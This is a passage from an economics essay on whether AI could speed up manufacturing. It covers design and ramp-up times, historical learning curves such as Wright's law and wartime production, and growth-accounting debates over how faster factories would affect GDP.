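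Avoiding mistakes could save more time than speeding up the design. Wang cites a 2024 survey in which only 14% of chip projects had a working design the first time they went into production, and 75% ran late. A full second attempt takes another 12 to 20 weeks in the plant, all of which would be saved if AI found the error beforehand. But Wang doesn't claim that current systems reduce the number of repeat attempts. Wang also models scenarios with invented speed-ups for each stage, in which a chip project would go between 1.16 and 2 times faster over the next three to five years. Even in the most optimistic scenario, making the chips takes at most 10% less time.

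Intel began ramping up production on 18A, its latest process, in 2025 but didn't expect yields to reach the industry standard until 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's pivotal 18A process is making steady progress, but still lags behind*. Overclock3D's *Intel confirms steady 18A yield improvements and 14A progress* quotes Intel as saying that yields on a new process typically improve by about 7% a month. If that means 7% of the current level, yield takes about ten months to double. By mid-2026 production was ahead of target, which Intel (2026) attributes to better yields, faster production and more wafers. We can't use these figures to separate the effect of AI from that of ordinary engineering.

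### Batteries and chemicals

A chemical process that works in a pilot plant may fail in a bigger one for physical reasons. A tank that is ten times as wide and ten times as tall holds 1,000 times as much, but its walls have only 100 times the area. Each litre therefore has a tenth as much wall to lose heat through, so a reaction that was easy to cool can overheat. Mixing also changes with size, as does the oxygen supply, which probably affected GPT-5's protein recipes.

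Engineers usually deal with this by building plants of increasing size, each of which takes time to design, build and run. AI could help by predicting what will change at the next size. If this let a company safely skip one intermediate plant, it would probably save far more time than tuning each plant faster. But the predictions would have to be good, because a mistake in a full-sized plant costs much more to fix.

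The United States scaled up synthetic rubber production quickly during the Second World War. According to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, building the industry from almost nothing still took four years, even with huge government funding and wartime urgency.

Battery makers also can't quickly check how long their batteries last. A test of 1,000 charges at three a day takes 11 months. Partial tests could shorten this a lot for most designs, but makers would still want some full-length tests, especially for a new chemistry. Demand can change in the meantime. Renault's deputy chief technology officer gives the example of a company that committed its battery factory to one lithium chemistry and found two years later that customers wanted a cheaper one. Faster development would let companies make such choices later,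 with better information.

The Swedish company Northvolt is the best-known recent example of a scale-up that went badly. It had a pilot line running by 2020 and assembled the first cell at its main factory in Skellefteå at the end of 2021, but then struggled for years to make good cells in large numbers. BMW cancelled a €2 billion order in 2024, and Northvolt filed for bankruptcy in Sweden in March 2025. The company had taken about two years to get from the pilot line to its first commercial cell, but more than three years later it still hadn't reached the planned volume. Production trouble wasn't the only cause of its failure, because Northvolt was also expanding in several countries at once. Still, ramp-up looks like the stage where better diagnosis of defects would have helped most, and SK hynix already uses AI for similar work.

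### Building factories and raising output

Denain and Rivière estimate that building a new factory to add capacity usually takes 10 to 12 months in China, and can take as little as 6 to 9, but takes two years or more in most Western countries. Tesla's Shanghai factory made its first trial cars eight months after construction began.

Refitting an existing car plant in the United States takes 6 to 10 months. This suggests that American companies can install a production line reasonably quickly, and that much of the extra time needed for a new factory is spent preparing the site, getting permits and constructing the building. The comparison is imperfect because an existing plant also has trained workers and suppliers nearby. But if it's roughly right, AI that plans the production line better would address the smaller part of the delay.

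Denain and Rivière also look at how fast output grew when demand suddenly jumped. The table gives the factor by which output grew each year, before and after the jump.

| Case | Before | After | After divided by before |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
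| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | about 4.7 |
| Small attack drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | about 1.7 |

From the most comparable cases, they conclude that a jump in demand multiplies the ratio of one year's output to the previous year's by 1.4 to 2.2. Output that had been growing by 25% a year would then grow by 75% to 175%. They count the drones among these cases, but the drone figures give a multiplier of only 1.2, so the lower end of the range may be too high.

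These are increases in output, not in productivity. The United States made more planes largely by converting car factories and moving workers and materials into them. So the cases are most useful as a guide to how fast physical production can expand when money is hardly a constraint.

These records imply that production of humanoid robots would start slowly and then grow fast. Companies made about 16,000 of these robots in 2025. If demand soared at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think that production of 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030 would be clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million plausible. Companies would spend much of 2028 building capacity. Parts would also limit production, because the world currently makes enough precision gears for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion, and don't estimate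 how much faster advanced AI could make it.

### What AI could shorten, stage by stage

The table combines these cases. We have the least evidence on equipment delivery and commissioning (getting newly installed equipment to work as a system), so those two rows are mostly judgement.

| Stage | What mainly takes the time | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Decisions | Shorten it a lot, if managers also decide faster |
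| Tooling | Physical work | Let it start earlier, and reduce rework |
| Building | Physical work, plus approval in many Western countries | Improve planning and prepare applications |
| Equipment delivery | Physical work and suppliers' order queues | Help companies order sooner |
| Commissioning | Physical work and decisions about faults | Find faults faster |
| Validation | Physical time and approval | Replace some tests, where regulators allow it |
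| Ramp-up | Decisions, plus the physical time for each trial | Find the causes of defects in fewer trials |

The boundaries between these categories can move. Road testing takes physical time, but the amount of testing is partly a decision, as Volkswagen's trees show. A regulator could also accept more simulation once simulations have a good record of predicting real failures. AI robots could eventually speed up the physical work, but manufacturers would first have to build them.

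### What the fastest producers have already achieved

An established carmaker that matched the current development time of Chinese companies would cut its own from 45 months to 24, saving 21 months. Reaching the 18 months that IAT and the carmakers' association expect from AI would save another six, so more than three-quarters of the total improvement would come from catching up. The pattern is similar for factories, where the gap between Western countries and China is more than a year, and for chip plants, where the best take little more than half as long per layer as slower ones.

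Not all of this gap should be treated as available. Chinese companies already use AI and simulation heavily, so a rival that copied them would be adopting some AI too, though not new AI. Other countries may not want 72-hour weeks or a fifth of the durability testing, and Chinese regulators now seem to have doubts about the reduced testing too. But suppliers interviewed for Mobility Global's *The real meaning of China Speed* attribute the Chinese advantage to coordination rather than haste, and other companies could copy that coordination. Renault's experience suggests that they can at least partly do so, although the Twingo relied on a Chinese development centre and got about 45% of its parts from China.

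Much of the near-term productivity gain in rich countries would therefore be catch-up growth. AI might help companies catch up sooner, for example by coordinating teams that work in parallel. To help them overtake the leaders, AI would have to shorten the 18 to 24 months that the fastest carmakers need. The proposed Chinese rules would require at least 12 of those months for environmental validation.

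## What past learning curves show

Ramp-up is the steep early part of a learning curve that can continue for as long as a plant makes a product. In 1936 Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of building a given model of aeroplane falls by a constant percentage each time the plant's cumulative output doubles. Economists have since found similar curves for products from ships to memory chips.

AI could change these curves a lot or hardly at all, depending on why costs fall. If costs fall simply because the plant has made more units, faster thinking won't help much, since the plant still has to make them. If costs fall because engineers study the process and run trials, AI could do much of that work, and costs could fall after the plant has made far fewer units.

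### Wright's law

The formula is c = c₁ × Z^(−b), where c is the cost of the latest unit, c₁ is the cost of the first, Z is the number made so far and b measures how fast cost falls. Doubling Z multiplies cost by 2^(−b). Wright's aircraft got about 20% cheaper with each doubling, so b was about 0.32. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) estimates the same 20% fall from 152 wartime records for aircraft, ships and vehicles when it ignores every other influence on cost.

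Suppose the first unit costs $1,000 and unit cost falls 20% with each doubling of cumulative output. The second unit then costs $800, the fourth $640 and the eighth $512. The same percentage fall from the 1,000th unit takes 7,000 more units instead of seven, so products tend to get cheaper more slowly as they age. If a product's cumulative output grows by 7% a year, it doubles about every ten years, and cost falls by about 2.2% a year. Muth's search model gives a curve of the same shape if every unit made brings one more trial.

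### Good forecasts, unknown causes

Wright's law has a good forecasting record. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six formulas on cost and output records for 62 technologies, using the earlier part of each record to predict the later part. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but the number of doublings of output needed to halve a product's cost ranged from about one to about ten.

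But a generalised version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year regardless of output, forecast costs almost as well. Output of these technologies tended to grow exponentially, and when output grows at a steady rate, cumulative output eventually does too. If cumulative output doubles every ten years, a 20% fall in cost per doubling is nearly the same as a 2.2% fall each year. We therefore can't tell from the forecasting record whether making more units lowers the cost.

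The causation can even run the other way, because a cheaper product sells more. Lafond and colleagues explain this with a model by the economist William Nordhaus. Suppose that progress elsewhere in the economy lowers a product's cost by 3% a year and that the factory learns nothing from production. Demand grows by 6% a year, plus 1% for each 1% fall in price. Output then grows by about 9% a year and doubles in a little under eight years, during which cost falls by about 21%. An economist who plotted cost against cumulative output would see a textbook learning curve. But a government that paid the factory to double its output wouldn't lower the cost, and neither would an AI that learned more from each unit.

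### Experience and time in wartime factories

To separate these causes, researchers need cases where output changed sharply for reasons unrelated to cost. Lafond and colleagues use American military production in the Second World War, when orders depended mainly on what the armed forces needed. Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943 and was making 400 a month by September, but output dropped steeply by the following spring and never returned to its peak. The labour needed per car still fell more or less continuously, roughly in step with the growth in cumulative output.

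Lafond and colleagues estimate how much of the fall in cost was associated with cumulative output (experience) and how much with the passage of time. The table converts their estimates into falls in cost per doubling of cumulative output. The 16% in the first row is lower than the 20% above because it comes from month-to-month changes, which they consider more reliable.

| Data | Measure of cost | Fall per doubling, ignoring time | Fall per doubling, allowing for time | Share of the total fall that went with time |
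|---|---|---|---|---|
| 152 records for aircraft, ships and vehicles | Labour hours per unit | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| 523 military products | Cost per unit | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| 7 branches of the War Department | Contract prices | 12% | 7% | 54% |

They conclude that experience and time mattered about equally. The result for labour hours is the most robust. In the contract data, the effect of experience disappears if the model allows each branch its own time trend, although that estimate is very imprecise. The effect of experience also varied a lot between products, and for some it was very small.

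This is fairly good evidence that learning curves aren't just an artefact of rising demand. It is less informative about AI, because "experience" here covers everything that grew with a product's output, including any research on how to make it. Lafond and colleagues had no monthly figures for research on each product, so they couldn't separate the effects of research from those of learning on the job.

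The "time" category is just as broad. In the labour data, hours per unit fell by about 2.2% a month, or about 23% a year, for reasons unrelated to experience. That is far too fast for ordinary technical progress, and probably reflects the equipment factories were installing at the time. The split between experience and time therefore gives a reasonable estimate of how extra orders would affect cost, but not of how extra analysis would.

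### New equipment that looks like learning

Equipment certainly contributed to productivity gains in building Liberty ships, the cargo ships that American yards built in large numbers during the Second World War. The labour needed per ship fell sharply, and in 1965 the economist Leonard Rapping attributed this largely to learning by workers and their organisations. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 2001) added archive records of the yards' investment and the ships' quality. The estimated rate of learning depended heavily on whether the calculation included the investment data. Lafond and colleagues read the study as showing that most of the gain in labour productivity came from extra capital.

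Added capital could look like learning. Suppose a yard triples its equipment per worker, and that a 1% rise in equipment per worker raises output per worker by a third of a percent, a typical assumption. Output per worker then rises by 44%, and hours per ship fall by 31%, even if nobody has learned anything. If the equipment arrives gradually while the yard is building ships, a graph of hours against ships built will show a smooth decline. AI could help the yard choose its cranes, but the yard would still have to buy and install them. TFP would rise by much less than output per worker.

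Some of the gain came from building worse ships. Thompson (1997), a draft of the same paper, found that as output per worker rose at Calship, one of the largest yards, its ships became more likely to develop serious fractures that endangered their crews. The draft attributed virtually all of the productivity gain to capital, lower quality and other changes in production, a stronger claim than the published version makes. A cost measure that ignores quality could similarly mislead a plant using AI if the software is instructed to cut hours but has no data on defects such as fractures.

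Jovanovic (1995) argues that much of what looks like learning by doing comes from costly investments that firms make when they start a new product or process. They train workers, assign extra engineers and get new equipment running, and the benefits last. Even so, Jovanovic thinks the large number of examples makes a strong case that learning by doing matters.

AI could directly supply one kind of investment, extra engineering time, but not extra machines, which are physical. Suppose a company can afford to keep 20 engineers on a new production line for only three months, and costs fall quickly until they leave. If AI could do most of their analysis cheaply, the company could continue the work for as long as it kept finding improvements.

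### What else plants need besides output

Unlike the shipyards, the melt shop that doubled its output spent little on equipment. *Small Steps for Workers, a Giant Leap for Productivity* (Hendel and Spiegel, 2014), the published version of their study, puts total investment at about $25 million, or 3% of the value of the steel billets made over the period. As in the earlier version, growth of about 3% a year remains unexplained.

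Output rose gradually, without jumping when the new equipment or the bonuses were introduced. Hendel and Spiegel suggest that crews had to make many small adjustments to get the full benefit of each change. If so, we can't neatly separate the gains from equipment and from learning, because the equipment would have raised output less without the adjustments. Faster trials would then also bring forward part of the return on new machines.

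The melt shop's current owner bought it several years before the study, and its chief executive recalled that production changed little from then until 1997. Managers spent that time working out how to run the shop and repairing relations with the workers. The shop kept making steel, so its cumulative output rose without much improvement. This is only one executive's recollection, but it suggests that output isn't enough by itself, and that somebody has to be able to act on what can be learned from it.

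Levitt and colleagues found that workers at the car plant played an important part in its learning but didn't retain most of the knowledge themselves. This fits with the plant's formal systems for measuring and improving production. AI could probably take over much of the measuring and diagnosis, but workers could report a fault only after the plant had built a car with it.

How much this limits AI depends on how rare the faults are. If a fault affects one car in 1,000, the plant has to build about 3,000 cars to have a 95% chance of seeing it. At the plant's average of nearly 4,000 cars a week, that takes less than a week. For a fault that affects one car in 100,000, reaching the same chance takes about a year and a half. An AI that understood the design well enough might predict some of these faults before production starts, but it couldn't find the rest until the plant had built enough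 cars for them to appear.

Some of the best evidence that deliberate analysis lowers costs comes from the chemical industry. Lafond and colleagues describe work by Sinclair and colleagues (2000), who found that the products whose costs followed production experience most closely also had their own research projects to improve the process. Their explanation is that a company gains more from a cheaper process when it makes a lot of the product, so higher output leads to more research, which lowers the cost.

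If this is right, cheaper research could lower production costs without any extra output. Companies could also research improvements to products that get no such attention today. A $1 million research project that saves $1 per unit pays for itself only if the company expects to make more than a million units. If AI cuts the project's cost to $100,000, that threshold falls to 100,000 units. Some projects would still need trials on the production line, though, and the cost of those would fall less.

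According to the same review, Irwin and Klenow (1994) found that makers of memory chips also learned a good deal from other companies' production, including companies in other countries. Funk and Magee (2014) found that technologies improve significantly before commercial production begins, when there is little production experience to learn from. Both findings suggest that at least some of what a plant gains from producing more is information it could get in other ways.

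### Could more intelligence replace experience?

People who forecast how fast AI could expand robot production disagree about whether Wright's law would still apply. Some expect a steeper learning curve, because a far more capable AI would need fewer experiments and less hands-on experience to cut costs by the same amount. They point out that scientific knowledge reduces the number of failures needed to get a design right. Engineers who know the physics and have precise measurements can build a rope bridge that carries the required load on the first attempt, whereas earlier builders might have needed a thousand failures.

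Others treat past curves as the best guide, and expect AI to produce a one-time drop in cost followed by the usual rate of decline. If AI learns ten times as much from each unit, the effect on cost is the same as if the factory had made ten times as many units. On a curve where cost falls 20% with each doubling of cumulative output, that lowers cost by 52% at every level of output, but the rate of decline per doubling stays the same.

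The table compares the two views. Each cost is a percentage of the first unit's cost when people run the factory. The steeper curve has twice the usual exponent, so cost falls by 36% per doubling.

| Units made | People | AI that learns ten times as much from each unit | AI on the steeper curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48% | 23% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 11% | 5.2% | 1.2% |
| 100,000 | 2.5% | 1.2% | 0.06% |

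After ten units the two AIs are level. But to stay on the steeper curve, the AI must learn as much from its first 1,000 units as people would from a million. Its advantage per unit would have to grow from 10 times to 1,000 times, and people who expect the usual curve see no reason why it would keep growing.

One answer is that people may stop improving. Ten-year-olds building robots probably wouldn't reach a professional company's costs just by making ten times as many. Their costs would level off much higher, and the professionals' advantage would then grow with every robot made. Adults might be in the same position compared with a much more capable AI. Defenders of the usual curve accept that this could happen, but describe it as people reaching a limit while AI continues along the same curve. They also accept that AI might discover something as valuable as the scientific method, which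 could make each unit produced worth 10,000 times as much experience. On a 20% curve that would lower cost by 95%, and if the gain arrived gradually, it could look like a steeper curve for a long time.

Historical studies support the claim that learning depends on who is in charge. Lafond and colleagues cite Allan Searle's 1945 study of wartime shipbuilding, in which the speed of cost reduction varied more between yards than between types of ship within a yard. Better management is a likely reason. But these records cover only a few years, and a yard that improves faster at first may just be catching up. Lafond and colleagues also warn that some of the variation between short records is chance. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that a more capable organisation keeps reducing costs faster for long.

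The car plant counts against the rope-bridge argument. It belonged to a major carmaker with professional engineers and long experience of launching new models, yet it still averaged about 70 defects per car at the start. Physics is largely enough to design a bridge for a known load, but a production line has hundreds of processes that can interfere with each other, and much of the information needed to fix them doesn't exist until the line is running. A far more capable AI would presumably start with fewer defects and remove them sooner, but it would probably still need to learn from some of the cars the line produced.

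A large one-time drop in costs seems more likely than a permanently steeper learning curve, although the drop could take years. Its size is much harder to estimate. If AI learned ten times as much from each unit, the wartime estimates that allow for the passage of time imply falls of 39% in labour hours for aircraft, ships and vehicles, 22% in contract prices and 12% in the unit cost of military products generally. All three are well below the 52% implied by the standard curve, in which costs fall 20% each time cumulative output doubles.

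Those figures could be too low, because they assume AI does not speed up the improvements that came with time. They could also be too high if some of the gains attributed to experience came from new equipment. The tenfold advantage is a guess. The war was a test of what happens when output suddenly jumps, but none of these studies covers a comparable jump in engineering effort while output stays the same.

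## Growth accounting: from faster factories to the whole economy

Even a very large fall in factory costs would have a limited effect on a rich economy, because factories are a small part of it. Manufacturing produces roughly a tenth of US GDP. If its productivity grew by 10% a year instead of 1%, and nothing else changed, productivity in the whole economy would grow 0.9 percentage points a year faster, a tenth of the extra 9 points. That would still be a big change, equal to three-quarters of the 1.2% a year by which TFP in US private business grew between 1950 and 2023 (Jones and Tonetti, 2026, *Past Automation and Future A.I.*). But the boost would probably shrink over time, even if manufacturing productivity kept growing by 10% a year.

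### Weighting the sectors

This calculation uses Hulten's theorem, under which an economy's TFP growth is the sum of its sectors' TFP growth rates, each multiplied by the sector's size. Economists measure size in two ways, and mixing them up gives the wrong answer.

Suppose a steel plant sells $100 of bars. It buys $60 of scrap and electricity from other firms, and its own labour and machinery add the other $40, which is its value added. If the plant learns to make 1% more steel from the same inputs, the gain is worth $1, which is 1% of sales but 2.5% of value added. The gain as a share of GDP is therefore 1% times the plant's sales as a share of GDP, or equivalently 2.5% times its value added as a share of GDP. Multiplying 1% by the value-added share would count only $0.40 of the $1 gain.

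The sales weights for a whole economy add up to more than 100%, because scrap counts once when the dealer sells it and again in the price of the steel bars made from it. This double counting is correct because savings build up along a supply chain. If the scrap dealer, the steel plant and the carmaker each get 1% more output from the same inputs, the car gets more than 1% cheaper.

Results from individual plants usually count materials as an input, so they must be weighted by sales. US manufacturers' sales are roughly a quarter of GDP. If every factory got 10% more output from the same labour, machines and materials, GDP would rise by about 2.5%, not 1%. The 10% a year in the opening example is growth in value-added productivity, which for a plant like the steelworks means getting 4% more output from the same inputs every year.

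### Why the boost shrinks

Hulten's theorem is accurate only for small changes, because large ones alter the weights. Suppose productivity grows by 10% a year in factories and 1% elsewhere, and the elasticity of substitution between factory goods and everything else is one half. After 20 years, relative to everything else, factory goods cost 82% less and people buy about 2.3 times as many of them. The extra purchases don't make up for the lower price, so factories' share of spending falls from 10% to about 4.5%. Their extra 9 points of growth then add only 0.4 points to the total.

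By that time the economy is about 13% more productive than it would otherwise be. If factory goods eventually became free, the gain would level off at about 23%. So, at least with this elasticity, even permanently faster productivity growth in factories would raise only the level of productivity in the whole economy, not its long-run growth rate.

Economists call this pattern Baumol's cost disease. Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones, Tonetti's co-author) relied on it in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, his review of Davidson's 2021 report. He gives the example of an Illinois farmer who harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one combine harvester. Farming has fallen from about half of GDP to a couple of percent, so further feats like this hardly affect total GDP.

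Makers of computers and electronics come closest to the 10% example. Jones and Tonetti report that their TFP grew by 12.8% a year from 1987 to 2017, enough to multiply it about 47 times. Yet the share of US business income that goes to owners of computing equipment rose only from around 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0%. (Much of the growth presumably came from better chips rather than cheaper ways of making the same chips, so it isn't a pure case of process improvement.)

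How quickly the boost fades depends on what else happens. The table varies the example, with an elasticity of one half unless stated otherwise.

| What changes | Added to annual growth at first | Added after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Factories only | 0.9 points | 0.4 points |
| Factories only, with an elasticity close to zero | 0.9 points | 0.2 points |
| Factories only, but new products keep their share at 10% | 0.9 points | 0.9 points |
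| Factories, plus 1 extra point of growth in half of all other sectors | 1.35 points | 0.9 points |

The last row matters because services also have processes to optimise. A hospital can try different schedules for its operating theatres, and a warehouse can try different layouts. Some of these trials are quicker than factory trials, such as the tests Amazon and Google constantly run on their web pages. In the table, one extra percentage point of growth in half of the other sectors eventually contributes slightly more than nine extra points in factories. A small improvement in services from the same AI could therefore matter more in the long run than a much larger one in manufacturing.

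If people used the money they saved on existing manufactured goods to buy new kinds, factories would keep their share of the economy. In the example, new goods would have to attract extra spending worth about 0.4% of GDP every year. This is another reason it matters how fast new products are invented, as well as how fast production is tuned.

A single country could also avoid some of the decline by exporting more. If American goods became much cheaper than foreign ones, American factories could take customers from foreign factories, and manufacturing's share of the US economy might even rise. This wouldn't work for all the rich countries at once, because they are each other's main competitors.

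### Half of all tasks: 50%, fourfold or eightfold

The same arithmetic applies to tasks within an economy, but estimates of the gain differ widely. Benjamin Jones claims that if AI did half of all tasks with infinite productivity, income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson replied that it would rise fourfold.

Davidson's figure uses an elasticity of two-thirds. Let A be the output of the tasks that AI takes over and B the output of the rest. Total output is

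Y = (½A^ρ + ½B^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/elasticity.

With an elasticity of two-thirds, ρ is −½. If A and B both start at 1, Y is also 1. As A grows without limit, A^(−½) shrinks to zero and the first term disappears, leaving (½B^(−½))^(−2), which equals 4B. Since B is still 1, output approaches four times its starting level.

This leaves out the people who used to do the tasks in group A. If they were half the workforce, and they all move to group B and are equally good at its tasks, B doubles and output rises eightfold. The table gives the results for other elasticities.

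| Elasticity between tasks | Freed workers do nothing | Freed workers move to the other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1x | 2x |
| 0.3 | 1.3x | 2.7x |
| 0.5 | 2x | 4x |
| 2/3 | 4x | 8x |
| 0.8 | 16x | 32x |

Jones doesn't state the elasticity behind the 50% figure. An elasticity of about 0.37 would produce it if the freed workers do nothing. If they all move to the remaining tasks and are just as productive there, those tasks have twice as many workers and output at least doubles, so no elasticity can give a figure as low as 50%. Jones may also have meant tasks that account for less than half of all costs. With an elasticity of one half and no movement of workers, tasks worth a third of costs give exactly 50%.

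The evidence on elasticity favours Jones. Jones and Tonetti cite estimates of the elasticity between labour and capital that range from about 0.3 to 0.7, and argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower. Davidson's two-thirds is near the top of that range. But ignoring the freed workers seems wrong for anything longer than a few years. An accountant can't become an electrician in a month, but many could retrain within a decade, and young people would choose other careers. With an elasticity of 0.3, output rises 2.7-fold if all the freed workers move to other work. Spread over ten years, that is growth of about 10% a year. So Davidson's broader point, that growth could be very fast before bottlenecks stop it, holds even with a lower elasticity.

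But it doesn't hold if AI speeds up a smaller share of tasks. If AI made only a tenth of the economy infinitely productive, total output would eventually rise by 16% with an elasticity of 0.3, or by 37% with an elasticity of two-thirds, even if every freed worker and machine moved to the rest of the economy.

The two also disagree about whether shortages of other inputs would hold AI back. Davidson expects a growing number of AIs to work on easing whatever shortages remain, for example by designing robots and controlling them remotely. Before that, AIs with access to a factory's private data could guide its workers in real time. Davidson thinks this guidance would be very valuable, because skilled workers earn much more than unskilled ones.

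Jones answers that more machines don't always remove a bottleneck. Self-driving cars replace the driver, but the passenger gets across town no faster, and adding more cars may make the traffic worse. Going faster requires a new kind of vehicle, and inventing one requires experiments that take a minimum amount of time. Rapid growth would also require new machines and buildings. If productivity grew 30% a year, it would double about every two and a half years, and Jones doubts that an economy could replace its equipment and buildings that quickly, or that the owners of the old ones would allow it. Davidson accepts that politics could cause significant delays, but expects that regions allowing the technology would pull ahead and others would copy them.

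### What people want more of

Bottlenecks can also come from what people want. Most households want only one or two refrigerators. When refrigerators get cheap, people spend the savings on holidays, surgery or lessons, which are harder to produce more efficiently. If half of the economy doubles its productivity every year and the other half never improves, overall growth eventually falls to zero, provided that people want some of both. This happens sooner if the first half improves faster.

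Productivity in some services may never rise much because their inefficiency is part of what people pay for. Few couples want a restaurant dinner to take half as long. As people get richer, they may also buy more handmade goods, which deliberately use more labour.

People can also choose to work less, so GDP may grow more slowly than productivity. If output per hour rises by 50% and people cut their hours by 20%, total output rises by only 20%. Shorter hours aren't a problem in themselves here, since the question is about productivity. People may be much better off, but the benefit would look smaller in GDP per person.

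The main reply is that some wants are very far from being met. In the exchange with Benjamin Jones, Davidson points out that some people already consume more than $1 million of goods and services a year, while average world income is about $10,000. Raising everyone to that level would take a hundredfold increase in output, all of which could be things that people already buy. Jones objects that much of this growth would be catch-up by poorer countries, which are often held back by corruption, conflict or weak property rights.

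Davidson's other example is medicine that greatly extends life. This seems a stronger reply, because people rarely decide they have enough health, and the rich spend heavily on it too. But it depends on inventing new treatments, because making existing pills more cheaply would run into the same limit as making refrigerators more cheaply.

### How much of past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti apply the idea of weak links to American economic history. In their model, output depends on many tasks, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between them, and either people or machines can do each one. A firm automates a task once a machine becomes as cheap as a worker, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine keeps getting better at the task while people hardly improve.

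They estimate that in private business, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. On average, 35% of income went to the owners of machines and other capital, so this advantage added about 1.3 points a year to TFP growth. Everything else subtracted 0.1 points, which brings the total to the observed TFP growth of 1.2% a year.

They then calculate what would have happened if machines had improved just as fast but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. The tasks machines already did would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero by 2023, instead of rising to 42%. At least 87% of TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. In carmaking, stopping further automation in 1987 would have eliminated 57% of TFP growth over the next 30 years.

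If this is right, it matters where a factory uses AI. Tuning an automated paint line improves a task that machines already do and that is probably a shrinking share of costs. Using the same trials to get a robot to install a car's wiring, which people still do, might contribute more to growth in the long run. These two uses overlap, because a company often has to tune a robot for months before it is good enough to replace anyone.

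The weakest part of the study is its measure of automation. No official statistics record what share of tasks machines did in 1950, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how automated each one was in different years. Its answers imply that the automated share of tasks in private business rose from about a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023. Jones and Tonetti haven't yet repeated the exercise enough times to measure how much the answers vary.

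The direction of the result is more believable than the 87% figure, which depends heavily on these answers and on the elasticity. If automation really happened half as fast, the minimum advantage of machines over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and Jones and Tonetti give no figure for the growth lost in that case. With an elasticity of 0.1, the loss is 57% instead of 87%, and with 0.5 it is 134%, meaning that productivity would have fallen. In their January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results, and they found that stopping automation would have eliminated essentially all TFP growth.

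### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti also use their model to project future growth, letting automation speed up research as well as production. If AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with steady growth.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, if machines everywhere improve as fast as they did in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and nearly reaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. The infinite income shouldn't be taken literally, because the model leaves out something that would stop the growth, such as a shortage of energy. If people always have to do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve.

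These numbers are still changing. In Charles Jones's May 2026 slides, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, growth in the computer-like scenario reaches 13% instead of nearly 10%.

In this model, faster process optimisation would appear as faster-improving machines. If AI made machines across all of private business improve 5 percentage points a year faster than people, up from 3.6, TFP growth would rise by about 0.6 points a year at first, given that capital earns 42% of income. The boost would then fade unless better machines also took over new tasks, which they do to some extent in the model. Reaching the computer industry's 9.5 points everywhere seems much less likely, because chips improved mainly by getting smaller, which furnaces and cranes can't do.

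Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post responding to a talk by Charles Jones, argues that the elasticity stops mattering once people are no longer the weak links. It predicts general-purpose robots as capable as a typical person by around 2030, and economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. In Jones's model, growth can also explode once machines do every task, so the disagreement is mostly about timing, and it concerns robots more than factory optimisation, although cheaper robot production would help.

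### Forecasts for the next decade

Most forecasts of AI's effect over the next ten years use task accounting, a simpler method that multiplies a few estimates together. *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2025) summarises one example in which about 30% of tasks are exposed to AI, firms can profitably automate 20% of those, and automating them cuts their cost by 30%. The total saving is 1.8%, or 0.18 percentage points a year over ten years. Because the estimates are multiplied, raising each by 50% would more than triple the result.

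Partly for this reason, the forecasts vary widely. The table gives two that Jones and Tonetti cite, along with Bontadini and colleagues' own.

| Forecast | What it measures | Extra growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | TFP | less than 0.1 points | next decade |
| Aghion and Bunel | TFP | 0.7 points | next decade |
| Bontadini and colleagues, United States | labour productivity | up to 1 point | long run, no set date |
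| Bontadini and colleagues, Europe | labour productivity | 0.3 points | long run, no set date |

The rows aren't fully comparable, because labour productivity also rises when workers get more equipment or software. Aghion and Bunel reached their higher figure after questioning some of Acemoglu's empirical choices. Bontadini and colleagues also mention a forecast by the consultancy McKinsey of 3.5 points a year for labour productivity.

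Task accounting isn't well suited to estimating the effect of faster factory trials. It counts a one-time saving on tasks that people do today, so it always produces a gain in the level of productivity and leaves out any effect AI has on how quickly processes improve afterwards. For example, it includes the time an engineer saves by writing reports 30% faster, but not the monthly improvements to a furnace that come from what the engineer learned.

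Bontadini and colleagues come closer by treating AI as a better way to innovate. They divide the economy into an upstream part that produces knowledge, such as software, research and design, and a downstream part that uses it. For the United States, they assume upstream work is 15% of the economy and AI raises its TFP growth by 2.5 points a year. This directly adds about 0.4 points (0.15 × 2.5). Cheaper knowledge also leads the rest of the economy to use more of it, which adds another 0.6 points. For Europe, they assume a share of 10% and a gain of 1 point.

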